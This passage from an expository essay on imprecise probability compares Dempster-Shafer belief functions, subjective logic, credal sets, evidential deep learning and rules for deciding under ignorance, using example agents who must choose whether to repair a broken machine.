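| Yager's | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Smets's | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other masses by 0.19 so that they add up to 1. Two reports that contradict each other thus leave the agent with less ignorance than either report alone would. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

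In 1987 Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflicting mass to Ω, on the view that contradictory sources leave us not knowing. In Zadeh's example this gives the tumour a mass of only 0.0001. Under this rule, though, the agent with the two workshop reports looks much like N, and might collect more reports of the same kind when it should find out why these two disagree. Smets leaves the 0.81 on the empty set as a measure of conflict, separate from the 0.01 of ignorance. Unlike Yager's rule, this preserves Belnap's distinction between being told both and being told nothing.

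Yager's rule can also depend on the order of the reports. Suppose a third workshop agrees with the first and uses the same masses. The agent ends with 0.83 on "works" if it combines the two conflicting reports first, but 0.10 if it starts with the two that agree. It can avoid this by keeping the conflict separate until it has combined all three reports, and only then moving it to Ω.

All three rules assume that the reports are independent. An agent that hears the first workshop's report twice and counts it as two reports will reduce its ignorance mass from 0.1 to 0.01. Such double counting is hard to avoid when information arrives second-hand. Smets describes two colleagues who have each combined the testimony of two witnesses, with one witness in common. Anyone who then combines the colleagues' beliefs counts the shared witness twice.

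### Betting on a belief function

A belief function does not directly give an expected utility. Smets accepts the standard arguments that coherent decisions require a probability function, but denies that this function has to describe what the agent believes. In his model the agent holds its beliefs at a *credal* level and makes decisions at a *pignistic* level, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. To move from one to the other, it divides each mass equally among the answers in its set. In the notation of *A new probabilistic transformation of belief mass assignment* (2008), with |A| for the number of answers in A, the *pignistic probability* of an answer x is:

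BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / (|A| × (1 − m(∅))), over all sets A that contain x

N's mass of 1 on Ω becomes 0.5 for success and 0.5 for failure. In the murder case, the pignistic probability that the killer is a man is 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 0.85, the number Smets had rejected as a description of belief. The ignorance mass has no separate effect on the choice because the agent spreads it evenly just before choosing. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) further links pignistic probability to the principle of indifference. If an agent knows only that the true probabilities belong to a certain set, its pignistic probability equals that of a Bayesian who starts with a uniform density over the possible probability functions.

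The pignistic probability again depends on how the possible answers are described. If N's list contains success and twelve kinds of failure, success still has belief 0 and plausibility 1, but its pignistic probability falls from 1/2 to 1/13. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports that Smets assumed the agent had already chosen a "betting frame", which leaves open how to choose one. The same review describes an alternative that makes each answer's probability proportional to its plausibility, but for a vacuous belief this gives the same equal shares.

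If the agent applies the conversion to payoffs instead of to states of the world, it may prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) contains an example of this, and here is a simpler one. Suppose the agent has no idea which of three faults a machine has. Option A pays 10, 1 or 0, depending on the fault, and option B pays 10, 0 or 0. Averaging over the distinct payoffs gives 11/3 for A and 5 for B, because B's two zeros count only once. Averaging over the faults gives 11/3 for A and 10/3 for B, which correctly ranks A higher.

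Whether the agent stores masses or probabilities still matters, because it may learn more before it acts. If the murder case has a third suspect, Mary, and the masses are 0.7 on "Phil or Tom" and 0.3 on all three, the pignistic probabilities are 0.45 for Phil, 0.45 for Tom and 0.1 for Mary. If the agent then learns that Phil is innocent and conditionalises these probabilities, Tom's rises to 0.82. If it instead transfers the masses to the remaining suspects and then converts them to probabilities, Tom's rises to 0.85. Dubois and colleagues defend separating representation from decision because an agent also represents knowledge in order to revise it, and because they hold that a Bayesian theory of decisions is consistent with a non-Bayesian representation of knowledge.

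### Opinions with a base rate

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, makes the default visible. An *opinion* on a yes-or-no question has four parts: belief *b*, disbelief *d*, uncertainty *u* and a base rate *a*. The first three add up to 1, and correspond to the masses on yes, on no and on Ω. The base rate is the probability the agent would use if it had no evidence from the case at hand. The probability for making decisions is:

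P = *b* + *a* × *u*

With a base rate of one half, this is the pignistic probability. Jøsang also gives a rule for turning observations into opinions, which Dempster-Shafer theory leaves open. After *r* successes and *f* failures, with a prior weight of 2:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *f* + 2),  *d* = *f*/(*r* + *f* + 2),  *u* = 2/(*r* + *f* + 2)

The uncertainty is 2/2 = 1 for N, 2/6 ≈ 0.333 for W, and 2/102 ≈ 0.020 for S. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Beta distribution, Beta(*r* + 2*a*, *f* + 2(1 − *a*)). With a base rate of one half, the three agents have the same Beta distributions as before.

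The base rate is more useful when it differs from one half. Suppose four in five of this manufacturer's repair methods succeed, so all three agents use a base rate of 0.8. N's probability is then 0.8, W's is 0.6 and S's is 0.506. The base rate fully determines N's probability and hardly affects S's, and a reader can see from each opinion how much the base rate contributed.

The prior weight of 2 is a convention, chosen so that an agent with no evidence and a base rate of one half has a flat distribution. N's opinion therefore has the same unsupported consequences as Beta(1,1). The uncertainty depends only on the number of trials, so an agent that pools the two workshops' conflicting records (45 successes in 50 and 5 in 50) has the same uncertainty as S, 0.020.

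### Sets of probability functions

A credal set contains all the probability functions consistent with an agent's evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, every function in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these intervals do not fully describe the agent's belief. The probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every function, so "not red" has a definite probability, but the two intervals alone do not determine it.

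Credal sets can express anything that belief functions can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, every Dempster-Shafer belief function gives the lowest probabilities in some set of probability functions. A credal set can also contain two functions and nothing between them. The appendix describes three tennis matches from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In one, we know that the players are evenly matched. In another, we know nothing about either of them. In the third, we know that one is much better, but not which. A credal set for the third match could give the first server a 0.1 or 0.9 probability of winning and leave out 0.5. But Isaac Levi required credal sets to include every weighted average of their members, which he regarded as possible resolutions of the conflict, so his requirement would add 0.5 to the set.

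To update a credal set, the agent drops every function that gave the evidence a probability of zero and conditionalises the rest. Peter Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* (1996) is a practical way of doing this with counts. For a yes-or-no question, the set contains every Beta distribution with a fixed total weight *s* and a mean between 0 and 1. After *r* successes in *n* trials, the credence in another success ranges from *r*/(*n* + *s*) to (*r* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*).

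| Agent | Uncertainty in subjective logic | Interval with *s* = 2 | Interval with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| W | 0.333 | [0.333, 0.667] | [0.400, 0.600] |
| S | 0.020 | [0.490, 0.510] | [0.495, 0.505] |

When *s* = 2, the width of each interval equals the uncertainty in Jøsang's opinion. Jøsang uses the base rate to choose one point in the interval, whereas Walley keeps the whole interval.

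Walley designed the model so that its probabilities would not depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls two tubes of toothpaste and a jellyfish out of a bag. With *s* = 2, the probability that the next item is toothpaste is between 2/5 and 4/5, whether or not the agent has separate words for regular and travel-sized tubes. Maximum entropy gave different probabilities for the two vocabularies.

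The evidence does not determine *s*, which controls how fast the interval shrinks. The model also gives N some opinions it has no evidence for. With *s* = 2 and a mean of *t*, the probability that the next two repairs have different results is 4*t*(1 − *t*)/3, which is never more than 1/3. So before seeing any trials, N is at least two thirds sure that the next two repairs will both succeed or both fail. This means its credal set is not vacuous, even though its interval for one repair is [0, 1], the same as under complete ignorance.

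The width of an interval is a fair guide to how much evidence is missing only when the agent has been counting trials of one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Walley tentatively suggested using width as such a measure, but conflicting evidence can also make an interval wide. If an agent keeps the two workshops' records separate, the model gives [0.865, 0.904] for one and [0.096, 0.135] for the other. An agent that doesn't know which workshop its machine resembles has to allow for everything from 0.096 to 0.904. This is much wider than W's interval, although the agent has seen a hundred trials and W only four. An interval can also widen when the agent learns something, an effect known as dilation.

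### Belief inertia

A fully vacuous credal set has a more serious problem. Suppose N knows that its spare parts come from either a good batch, with which the method succeeds 90% of the time, or a bad batch, with which it succeeds 10% of the time. N has no evidence about which batch it has, so its credal set contains every probability *q* from 0 to 1 that the batch is good. After one success, each *q* becomes:

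*q*′ = 0.9*q* / (0.1 + 0.8*q*)

A probability of 0.1 rises to 0.5, and one of 0.5 rises to 0.9. But 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and the values in between still cover the whole range, so N's interval is still [0, 1]. A hundred more successes would not change it. This problem is called *belief inertia*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1980 book by Levi.

Some kinds of evidence should leave a vacuous belief vacuous. Giang requires that when an agent with no evidence about several possibilities learns only that some are false, it remain ignorant about the rest. If N learns that the pump is not at fault, it has no new reason to suspect the valve more than the cable. This inertia is harder to accept after a success, because a success is nine times as likely with the good batch as with the bad one.

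Excluding dogmatic functions, which start at exactly 0 or 1, does not rule out inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* cites a proof by the philosopher Aron Vallinder that it can still occur, even in sets of Beta distributions. Suppose N's set contains every Beta distribution. Each one responds to evidence, but an agent that began with Beta(1, 1,000,000) would still give the next success a probability of about 0.0001 after a hundred successes in a row. However many successes N sees, some distribution in its set will still give the next one a probability near 0. Walley's model learns because it gives every distribution the same small weight.

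Walley was untroubled by inertia. He regarded vacuous conclusions as the natural result of vacuous starting points, and recommended nearly vacuous sets for practical work. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that [0, 1] is never a legitimate state of belief. If N starts with [0.01, 0.99] for the good batch, three successes raise the lower limit to 0.88. If it starts with [0.0001, 0.9999], it needs five successes to reach 0.86, and it has no evidence for choosing one pair of limits over the other. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes this objection on behalf of people who think that beliefs should reflect only evidence. It adds that an agent with such limits on each toss of an unfamiliar coin must be almost certain that a long enough run of tosses will not all land the same way up, although it has no evidence against that.

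Another proposal changes the updating rule so that the agent also drops functions that gave the evidence a very low probability. Suppose N drops every function that gave its results less than 1% of the probability that the best function gave them. After three successes, its interval for the good batch is [0.86, 1]. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this approach needs more work, and the 1% threshold is as arbitrary as Rinard's limits. One advantage is that N can begin with no opinion at all, and the threshold only matters once evidence arrives.

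*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* prefers the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, which has no starting probabilities. Kyburg's intervals come from what the agent knows about frequencies. If between 90% and 95% of swans are white, the probability that a particular swan is white is [0.9, 0.95]. If the agent then learns that the swan is Australian, and that between 1% and 5% of Australian swans are white, the probability becomes [0.01, 0.05], because the narrower class takes precedence. The agent works out each interval afresh from its total evidence, so an earlier interval of [0, 1] does not prevent a narrower one later. But the new interval may differ from the one conditionalising would give, so the agent's present probabilities do not settle how it should bet after learning something. The paper concedes that this makes them unattractive as a guide for ideally rational decisions.

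Belief functions avoid inertia because combining a vacuous belief with new evidence leaves that evidence unchanged. Smets has a generalised version of Bayes' theorem that can start from a vacuous belief, and counts this as a major advantage. In the example of the two batches, one successful repair gives a mass of 0.81 to the good batch, 0.01 to the bad one, 0.09 to Ω and 0.09 to conflict. The pignistic probability of the good batch is then 0.94, whereas a Bayesian who began at 0.5 would have 0.9. N is therefore more confident than the Bayesian, and it is hard to see what evidence justifies the difference.

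Each of these workarounds adds a limit, a threshold or a rule that did not come from N's evidence. For a designer who can count trials, Walley's model seems the best compromise, because *s* is a single number that anyone can inspect and change.

### Neural networks that output evidence

In most machine learning there are no repeated trials to count, because every input is slightly different. *Evidential deep learning*, which Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir proposed in 2018, trains a neural network to output a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each of *K* possible answers. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes and has parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1. The uncertainty is *K* divided by the sum of the parameters. If a network had learned to output the number of successes and failures, its uncertainty for N, W and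 S would be the same as in subjective logic.

The network's training examples contain only inputs and correct answers, not how much evidence there was for each answer. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that the distributions which minimise the usual training losses put all their probability on a single point. The training loss is an average over the probabilities that the distribution covers. An average cannot be lower than its lowest value, so the loss is smallest when the distribution is concentrated on the probability with the lowest loss, however little data there is. In practice, engineers add a term to the loss that rewards spread and stop training early, so the remaining spread depends partly on these choices. The paper still uses the method as a heuristic that can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

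*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that when a network assigns no evidence to any answer, its training gradient vanishes, so it fails to learn from the examples where it most needs to. The effect is similar to that of belief inertia, but the cause is different. The paper proposes a different output function and an additional training term to restore the gradient.

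Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, reports the general conclusion that evidential deep learning is unsuitable for measuring uncertainty from missing knowledge, and proposes a test for any second-order model. A model passes if, among all the cases where it outputs the same distribution, the event happens as often as the distribution's mean implies. When a model passes, the spread of its distributions adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean. For example, such a model could give N's, W's and S's distributions to different inputs, and the repairs would succeed half the time in each group. The spread would be useful for deciding whether to gather more data, but not for predicting the next repair.

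*Decoupling Is Not Identification* (Wang, 2026) directly tested whether these outputs track evidence. Wang trained small networks to predict the next character of *Moby-Dick* from the previous eight. The exact number of times each eight-character string occurs in the training text shows how much evidence lies behind each prediction. The usual format, with αₖ = eₖ + 1, cannot express a confident prediction with little evidence, because giving one of 48 characters a probability of 0.99 requires parameters that add up to at least 4,700. Wang therefore also tried a format in which the network outputs its probabilities and its total evidence separately.

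The separate output did not help by itself. With standard evidential training, the total evidence had a correlation of 0.001 with the true counts, after controlling for the confidence of the predictions. When Wang trained a network on the counts for 80% of the strings, the correlation on the other 20% was 0.201. Wang also compared pairs of strings for which an ordinary network made the same prediction with almost the same confidence, but where one string had occurred at least twenty times and the other at most twice. The network trained on counts assigned more evidence to the more common string in 82% of the pairs, compared with 53% for the network with standard training. The network trained on counts was also better than chance at recognising strings that had never occurred in training, while the spread of an ordinary network's probabilities was useless for this.

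Even this network was poor at estimating the size of the counts. Guessing the same number for every string gave a smaller average error, because most of the strings were rare. Its evidence-based uncertainty was also a bad guide to which predictions to trust. Wang ranked the predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate over progressively larger selections. The average was 0.515 when ranking by evidence-based uncertainty and 0.283 when ranking by the ordinary spread of the probabilities. More than half of the errors were on strings that the network had seen in training, which can still have several likely continuations.

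The experiment used very small networks and text from a single novel, and the main correlations cover only strings that nearly always had the same continuation. Larger models may behave differently, but the theoretical criticism does not depend on model size, and Wang's results agree with it. Designers who want a network's output to represent the weight of evidence have to decide what counts as evidence and train the network on that.

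## Choosing when no more evidence can be had

An agent that has to act now cannot respond to a lack of evidence by looking for more. Suppose N, W and S each own a broken machine and must immediately either sell it for 0.45 or try once to repair it. A repaired machine is worth 1, and a machine is worthless after a failed attempt. The buyer fixed the price before seeing the machines, so the price carries no information about the method.

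If all three have a credence of 0.5, the attempt has an expected value of 0.5 for each of them, and they should make it. If they have credal sets instead, the attempt has an expected value under each probability function in the set. With the intervals from Walley's model, these values run from 0 to 1 for N, from 0.333 to 0.667 for W, and from 0.490 to 0.510 for S. The attempt is the better choice under every function in S's set, but under only some of those in N's and W's, so N and W need a further rule.

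### Six rules for one choice

An agent using *maximin* chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The lowest expected value of attempting the repair is 0 for N, 0.333 for W and 0.490 for S, so only S attempts it. Chandler notes that this rule yields the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. It is also extremely cautious. N would sell the machine for 0.01 and, if nobody would buy it, would see no advantage in attempting the repair over throwing the machine away.

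The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing an option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest values. With equal weights, the attempt is worth 0.5 to all three agents, so they all make it. As the weight on the lowest value rises, N switches to selling at a weight of 0.55 and W at a weight of 0.65, while S never switches.

*Minimax regret* picks the option whose greatest possible regret, meaning its shortfall from the best available option, is smallest. If N attempts the repair, its expected value may be 0 when selling would have brought 0.45, so its greatest regret is 0.45. If N sells, it may give up an attempt worth 1, for a regret of 0.55. N therefore attempts the repair. W does too, since its greatest regret is 0.117 if it attempts the repair and 0.217 if it sells. S also attempts it, since doing so carries no possible regret. When the choice is between one risky option and a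 sure amount, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule with equal weights both compare the sure amount with the midpoint of the risky option's interval. All three agents' intervals have the same midpoint, so the agents' evidence doesn't affect the choice here under either rule.

Isaac Levi's condition of *E-admissibility* permits any option that at least one function in the credal set ranks best. N's and W's sets both contain functions that give success a probability of 0.6 and others that give it 0.4, so these agents may sell or not. Both options would still be permissible if the buyer raised the price to 0.46. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, because any small improvement breaks a tie.

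The economist Truman Bewley added a default rule: an agent keeps to the status quo unless a change is better on every function in its set. If N and W have already agreed to sell, they sell, and if they have already booked the repair, they go ahead with it. S attempts the repair in both cases. What N does therefore depends entirely on what counts as the status quo, which may be unclear when its machine is broken and it has arranged neither a sale nor a repair.

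| Rule | N | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a credence of 0.5 | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |
| Minimax regret | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |
| Maximin | Sell | Sell | Attempt |
| E-admissibility | Either | Either | Attempt |
| Bewley | Status quo | Status quo | Attempt |

A third option reveals differences that this table does not show. Suppose a second repair, also worth 1, works on exactly those machines where the original method fails. Under every function in N's set, one of the two repairs has at least an even chance of working, so selling is never the best option and E-admissibility rules it out. N still sells under maximin, because the expected value of either repair could be 0. A weaker condition called *maximality* also permits selling, since it excludes an option only when a single alternative is better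 under every function.

Under minimax regret, adding the rival repair changes N's choice from attempting the original repair to selling. N's greatest regret from selling is still 0.55, but its greatest regret from the original repair rises from 0.45 to 1, because the rival might have been certain to work.

Selling is hard to defend here if N has a fair coin. Tossing it to choose between the repairs gives an even chance of success whatever the machine is like, which is better than the sure 0.45 from selling on every function. Once N counts the coin toss as an option, it prefers the toss to selling under both maximin and minimax regret, and maximality rules out selling. The choices these rules recommend therefore depend on whether the agent has noticed all its options.

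Chandler also describes *interval dominance*, which excludes an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of another option. This is too permissive. It would allow N to pay a pointless fee of 0.1 before attempting the repair, because the range of expected values with the fee (−0.1 to 0.9) overlaps the range without it (0 to 1).

### When only the best and worst outcomes matter

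A mathematical result narrows the choice of rule for a completely ignorant agent. Hurwicz gave an early version in 1951, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him tidy it up, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Their joint version is *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977).

Arrow and Hurwicz laid down four conditions. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance*, spells out two of them, and Giang describes the others:

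- The agent's choices from different lists of options must fit a single ranking.
- Relabelling the possible states of the world must not affect the choice.
- If two states give the same outcome as each other for every available option, merging them must not affect the choice.
- If an option is acceptable, so is any available option that is at least as good in every state.

Under these conditions, only the best and worst outcomes of each option can matter. Because states can be relabelled and merged, it matters whether any state leads to an outcome, but not how many do. Suppose an option yields 0, 0.7 or 1, depending on which of three states holds. It is at least as good as an option that yields 0, 0 and 1 in those states, and no better than one that yields 0, 1 and 1. Those two options are equally good because they have the same possible outcomes, 0 and 1, so the first option must be equally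 good too.

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule satisfy the conditions. So do rules that vary the weights on the best and worst cases, such as by how far apart they are. Minimax regret fails because it does not produce a single ranking, as in the rival repair example. Expected utility with equal probabilities violates the merging condition. N would attempt the repair if it merged the twelve kinds of failure, but would sell the machine if it listed them separately, because that lowers its credence in success.

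The result implies, uncomfortably, that a repair that might yield 0, 0.1 or 1 is worth at least as much as one that might yield 0, 0.9 or 1 in the same three states. If N has any reason to think the middle outcome likely, it should reject this ranking, but then it is no longer completely ignorant. Giang reports that Nehring and Puppe reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from different assumptions. They assumed that the preference between two outcomes does not depend on which other outcomes accompany them, and that small changes in the outcomes do not cause sudden jumps in preference.

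### Deciding in stages

Hurwicz's rule is less extreme than maximin, but it can give the same prospect different values depending on whether the agent considers it all at once or in stages. Suppose N's machine is either an old model (A), on which the method may work or fail, or a new model (B), on which it always works. N has no evidence about which model it has, or about whether the method would work on an old one.

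If N considers all the outcomes together and weights the worst (0) and the best (1) equally, the repair is worth 0.5. N could also work backwards. The repair is worth 0.5 if the machine is old and 1 if it is new, and the average of these values is 0.75. If a buyer offered 0.6, N would sell under the first method and attempt the repair under the second.

With a weight of α on the worst case, the repair is worth 1 − α when evaluated all at once and 1 − α² when evaluated in stages. Changing the weights makes these values equal only if α is 0 or 1, which puts all the weight on one case.

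Giang calls the missing property *sequential consistency*. An agent has it if replacing each later stage with its value never changes the value of the whole. Expected utility has it because averaging the averages for each stage gives the overall average. Giang considers it especially important for artificial agents, since planning methods that work backwards through a decision tree depend on it.

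He proves that under complete ignorance, a rule that uses only best and worst outcomes, responds smoothly to changes in them and never penalises an improvement is sequentially consistent only if it has this form, for some fixed number *a* between 0 and 1:

- the value is the best outcome, if that is no higher than *a*;
- the value is the worst outcome, if that is no lower than *a*;
- otherwise the value is *a*.

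The value is thus the median of the three numbers. The constant *a* is what the agent would accept in exchange for an unknown outcome of 0 or 1, so an agent with a lower *a* is more averse to ignorance. Maximin corresponds to *a* = 0. With *a* = 0.5, N values repairing the machine of unknown model at 0.5 by either route. In the original choice, N attempts the repair if *a* is above 0.45 and sells if it is below.

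Giang's rule is consistent but has a serious drawback. With *a* = 0.5, a repair that will yield somewhere between 0 and 0.5 is worth 0.5, and so is one that will yield somewhere between 0.5 and 1. N would have no preference between them, even though the second repair's worst outcome is as good as the first's best. An agent could instead keep Hurwicz's rule, choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it, but it would then sometimes have to pass over the option that looks best at a later stage.

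### Higher stakes, more confidence

None of these rules depends on how much the decision matters. Under maximin, N is as cautious about a machine worth a few pounds as about one worth a fortune. Hill makes this objection in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, using the example of an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Under maximin, an agent that uses every probability from 0 to 1 to value a bet on black with $1 billion at stake must do the same when the stake is $1.

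Hill's remedy is to give the agent several credal sets, one inside another, which he calls a *confidence ranking*. The agent holds a judgement with high confidence if it is true of every function in a large set, and with low confidence if it is true only of those in a small set. Hill compares this to a scientific community with leading scientists at the centre, then all professors, then all active researchers. A claim that everybody accepts deserves more confidence than one that only the leading scientists accept.

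A second component of Hill's model, the *cautiousness coefficient*, assigns a set to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. The agent then applies an ordinary rule such as maximin to that set, so it relies only on beliefs it holds with enough confidence for that decision.

In a simple version for the three agents, Walley's constant *s*, which controls how wide an interval is, grows with the stakes. Suppose the agents use maximin and the price offered stays at 45% of the value of a working machine. W's lower limit is 2/(4 + *s*), which is above 0.45 only while *s* is below about 0.44. S's is 50/(100 + *s*), which stays above 0.45 until *s* reaches about 11. So as the stakes rise, W switches from attempting the repair to selling much sooner than S does. N's lower limit is 0 for any positive *s*. At *s* = 0 Walley's formula is undefined for N, which has no trials, so N needs a default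 even for a trivial decision.

This model handles the difference between W and S better than the rules in the table, because both the weight of evidence and the cost of a mistake affect the choice. Hill illustrates the appeal of this with a doctor who thinks two patients each have a 2/3 chance of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, while the evidence for the other is contradictory and 2/3 is only a best guess. An expected-utility maximiser must recommend the same treatment for both, but it seems reasonable to be more cautious with the second.

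The evidence does not determine the cautiousness coefficient, which Hill treats as an expression of the decision-maker's attitudes, much like a utility function. He sees this as an advantage because scientists can supply the confidence ranking and policymakers can decide how much confidence a decision requires. Defining what counts as one decision is harder. An agent might accept a thousand small gambles one at a time but refuse the same gambles offered as a package, so the designer also has to specify which choices should have their stakes assessed together.

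### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for imprecise credences is acceptable. His argument works for any proposition, for example that the next repair will succeed. Bet A loses 10 if the repair succeeds and wins 15 if it fails. Bet B wins 15 if the repair succeeds and loses 10 if it fails. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered A and then immediately B. It will learn nothing in between, and it cares only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of 5, while rejecting both gains nothing.

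An agent with a single credence *p* in success expects 15 − 25*p* from A and 25*p* − 10 from B. It accepts A if *p* is below 0.6 and B if *p* is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. For W, the expected gain from each bet alone ranges from about −1.67 to 6.67. If W judges each bet alone, E-admissibility lets it reject A because its set includes a 0.667 probability of success, and then reject B because its set also includes a probability of 0.333. S accepts both bets because each has a positive expected gain on every function in its set.

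The argument has three premises. First, a perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one bet. Second, no acceptable rule for imprecise credences guarantees that it will. Third, perfectly rational agents do not have imprecise credences if there is no acceptable rule for acting on them. Most of Elga's paper defends the second premise by examining the rules that would prevent W from rejecting both bets.

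An agent whose credence is an interval could bet according to the midpoint. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval, since it would be strange for evidence too thin to fix a credence to fix an exact price for a bet. The result also depends on whether the agent takes midpoints before or after combining probabilities. Suppose a successful repair is worth 1 and requires two independent steps, each with a credence of [0.2, 0.8] in its success. Multiplying the two midpoints gives 0.25. But the probability that both steps succeed runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and the midpoint of that interval is 0.34. An agent offered a sure 0.3 instead would refuse the attempt on the first calculation and make it on the second.

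An agent might instead narrow its credal set to fit what it has just done. If W rejects A, it drops the probability functions that favoured A, keeps those that put success at 0.6 or more, and therefore accepts B. Elga replies that an action is not evidence for the beliefs that would justify it. Under this rule, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

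W could also keep its credences unchanged and plan to accept B if it rejects A. Or it could treat rejecting A and then B as an irrational sequence of two rational choices. Elga has the same objection to both proposals. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is offered B. B has the same possible payoffs whether she has just rejected A or has never heard of it, and she has no reason to care about having broken a plan. So rejecting B cannot be irrational in one case and rational in the other. Elga acknowledges that some theorists disagree because they think people who keep to their plans get more of what they want.

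### Which premise to reject

Some of Elga's critics accept that W should take at least one bet, and reply that maximin ensures this. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin along these lines in *Unsharp sharpness*. Mahtani (2016) sets out the reasoning in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. It works for W as follows.

If W has accepted A, it will accept B too, because the two together guarantee 5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −1.67. If W has rejected A, it will also reject B, because B alone has the same lowest expected value and rejecting it gives 0. W can work this out before the first offer, so its choice about A is between a sure 5 and nothing, and it accepts A.

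Under maximin, W would reject either bet if it were the only one on offer. Mahtani explains that Elga's objection about Sally does not apply here because B removes a risk for an agent that already holds A but creates one for an agent with no other bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not defeat maximin. He adds that maximin has its own drawback, since it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

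This defence does not work for E-admissibility, which permits W to accept or reject B whatever W did about A, so W cannot predict its later choice from knowing that W is rational. Chandler weakens Elga's principle so that it applies only to agents who know their own credal sets, remember their choices, and are certain that their beliefs about the bets will not change and that they will choose rationally later. Maximin satisfies this weaker principle, but Chandler proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance do not. He also objects that Elga gives no argument for the stronger version.

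Mahtani doubts that the defence of maximin is enough. She argues that agents with imprecise credences bet in unstable and unpredictable ways. If so, W may be unable to predict at the first offer what it will do at the second, which the defence requires. She thinks an answer may exist, but says it "does not come cheap".

Other critics deny that W must accept a bet. Levi held that a rational agent need not judge two choices by the same probability function, so W may use one function to reject A and another to reject B. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they defend rules that permit but do not require refusing both bets.

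W seems to do something wrong when it turns down a sure gain it could see coming, but the mistake may be in how it applies its rule, not in its credences. Accepting both bets is better than rejecting both on every function in W's set, so W would never choose to reject both if it applied E-admissibility to complete plans. It would then have to keep to its plan when the second bet arrives. Elga sees no reason why it should, but W can foresee that it would otherwise miss a sure gain of 5, which seems a good reason to become an agent that keeps to its plans.

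The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that imprecise credences could be the right response to the evidence even if every decision rule for them had a serious fault. People with values they cannot compare face similar trouble over sequences of choices, and few would conclude that all values must be comparable. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues instead that we can avoid Elga's conclusion by treating imprecise credences as a kind of vagueness.

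A related defence of indeterminate belief is that a forced response need not reveal what an agent already believed. If someone insists that N name a number, N may say 0.5, and if N has to act, it will either sell or attempt the repair. Neither response shows that N believed all along that the method had an even chance. N could have given the number only because someone demanded one, and it could have chosen between the options for reasons unrelated to their expected value.

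On this view, an agent first uses maximality to discard any option that is worse than some alternative on every function in its set. It then suspends judgement about which remaining option has the better consequences overall, and chooses between them on other grounds. Defenders of sharp credences object that this leaves too much open. The expected consequences might give someone who cares equally about everyone who will ever live no reason to prefer a malaria charity to one that grants the wishes of sick children, because saving lives changes the size of future populations in ways that could do good or harm. Proponents of the view accept this result, but add that such a person can still have other moral reasons to prefer the malaria charity, such as a duty to people who are in danger now.

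For N, the other grounds might be a promise to the buyer, or a rule against risking property that other people depend on. If N has no such grounds, maximality permits either option. The defence therefore rejects Elga's assumption that an account of rational belief must also settle what to do. A designer who wants N to act predictably must still give it a default.

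## What it is worth to search first

An agent that has time to look before it acts must decide whether looking is worth the trouble. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it, leaving out the observation's cost. For an agent with a single probability function, it is:

VOI = Σ P(*e*) × max EU(*a* | *e*) − max EU(*a*)

The sum is over the possible results *e* of the observation, and each maximum is over the available options *a*. EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of option *a* after the agent learns *e*. The first term is the agent's expected utility if it looks and then chooses, and the second is its expected utility if it chooses now. The agent should look if the difference is greater than the utility it would lose by looking.

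### One trial before one decision

Suppose a buyer offers N, W and S 0.5 each for their broken machines, and each agent can watch one trial of the repair method on a similar machine before deciding whether to sell. A repaired machine is again worth 1. All three agents have a credence of 0.5 that the repair will work, so without watching the trial, selling and attempting the repair are each worth 0.5 to them.

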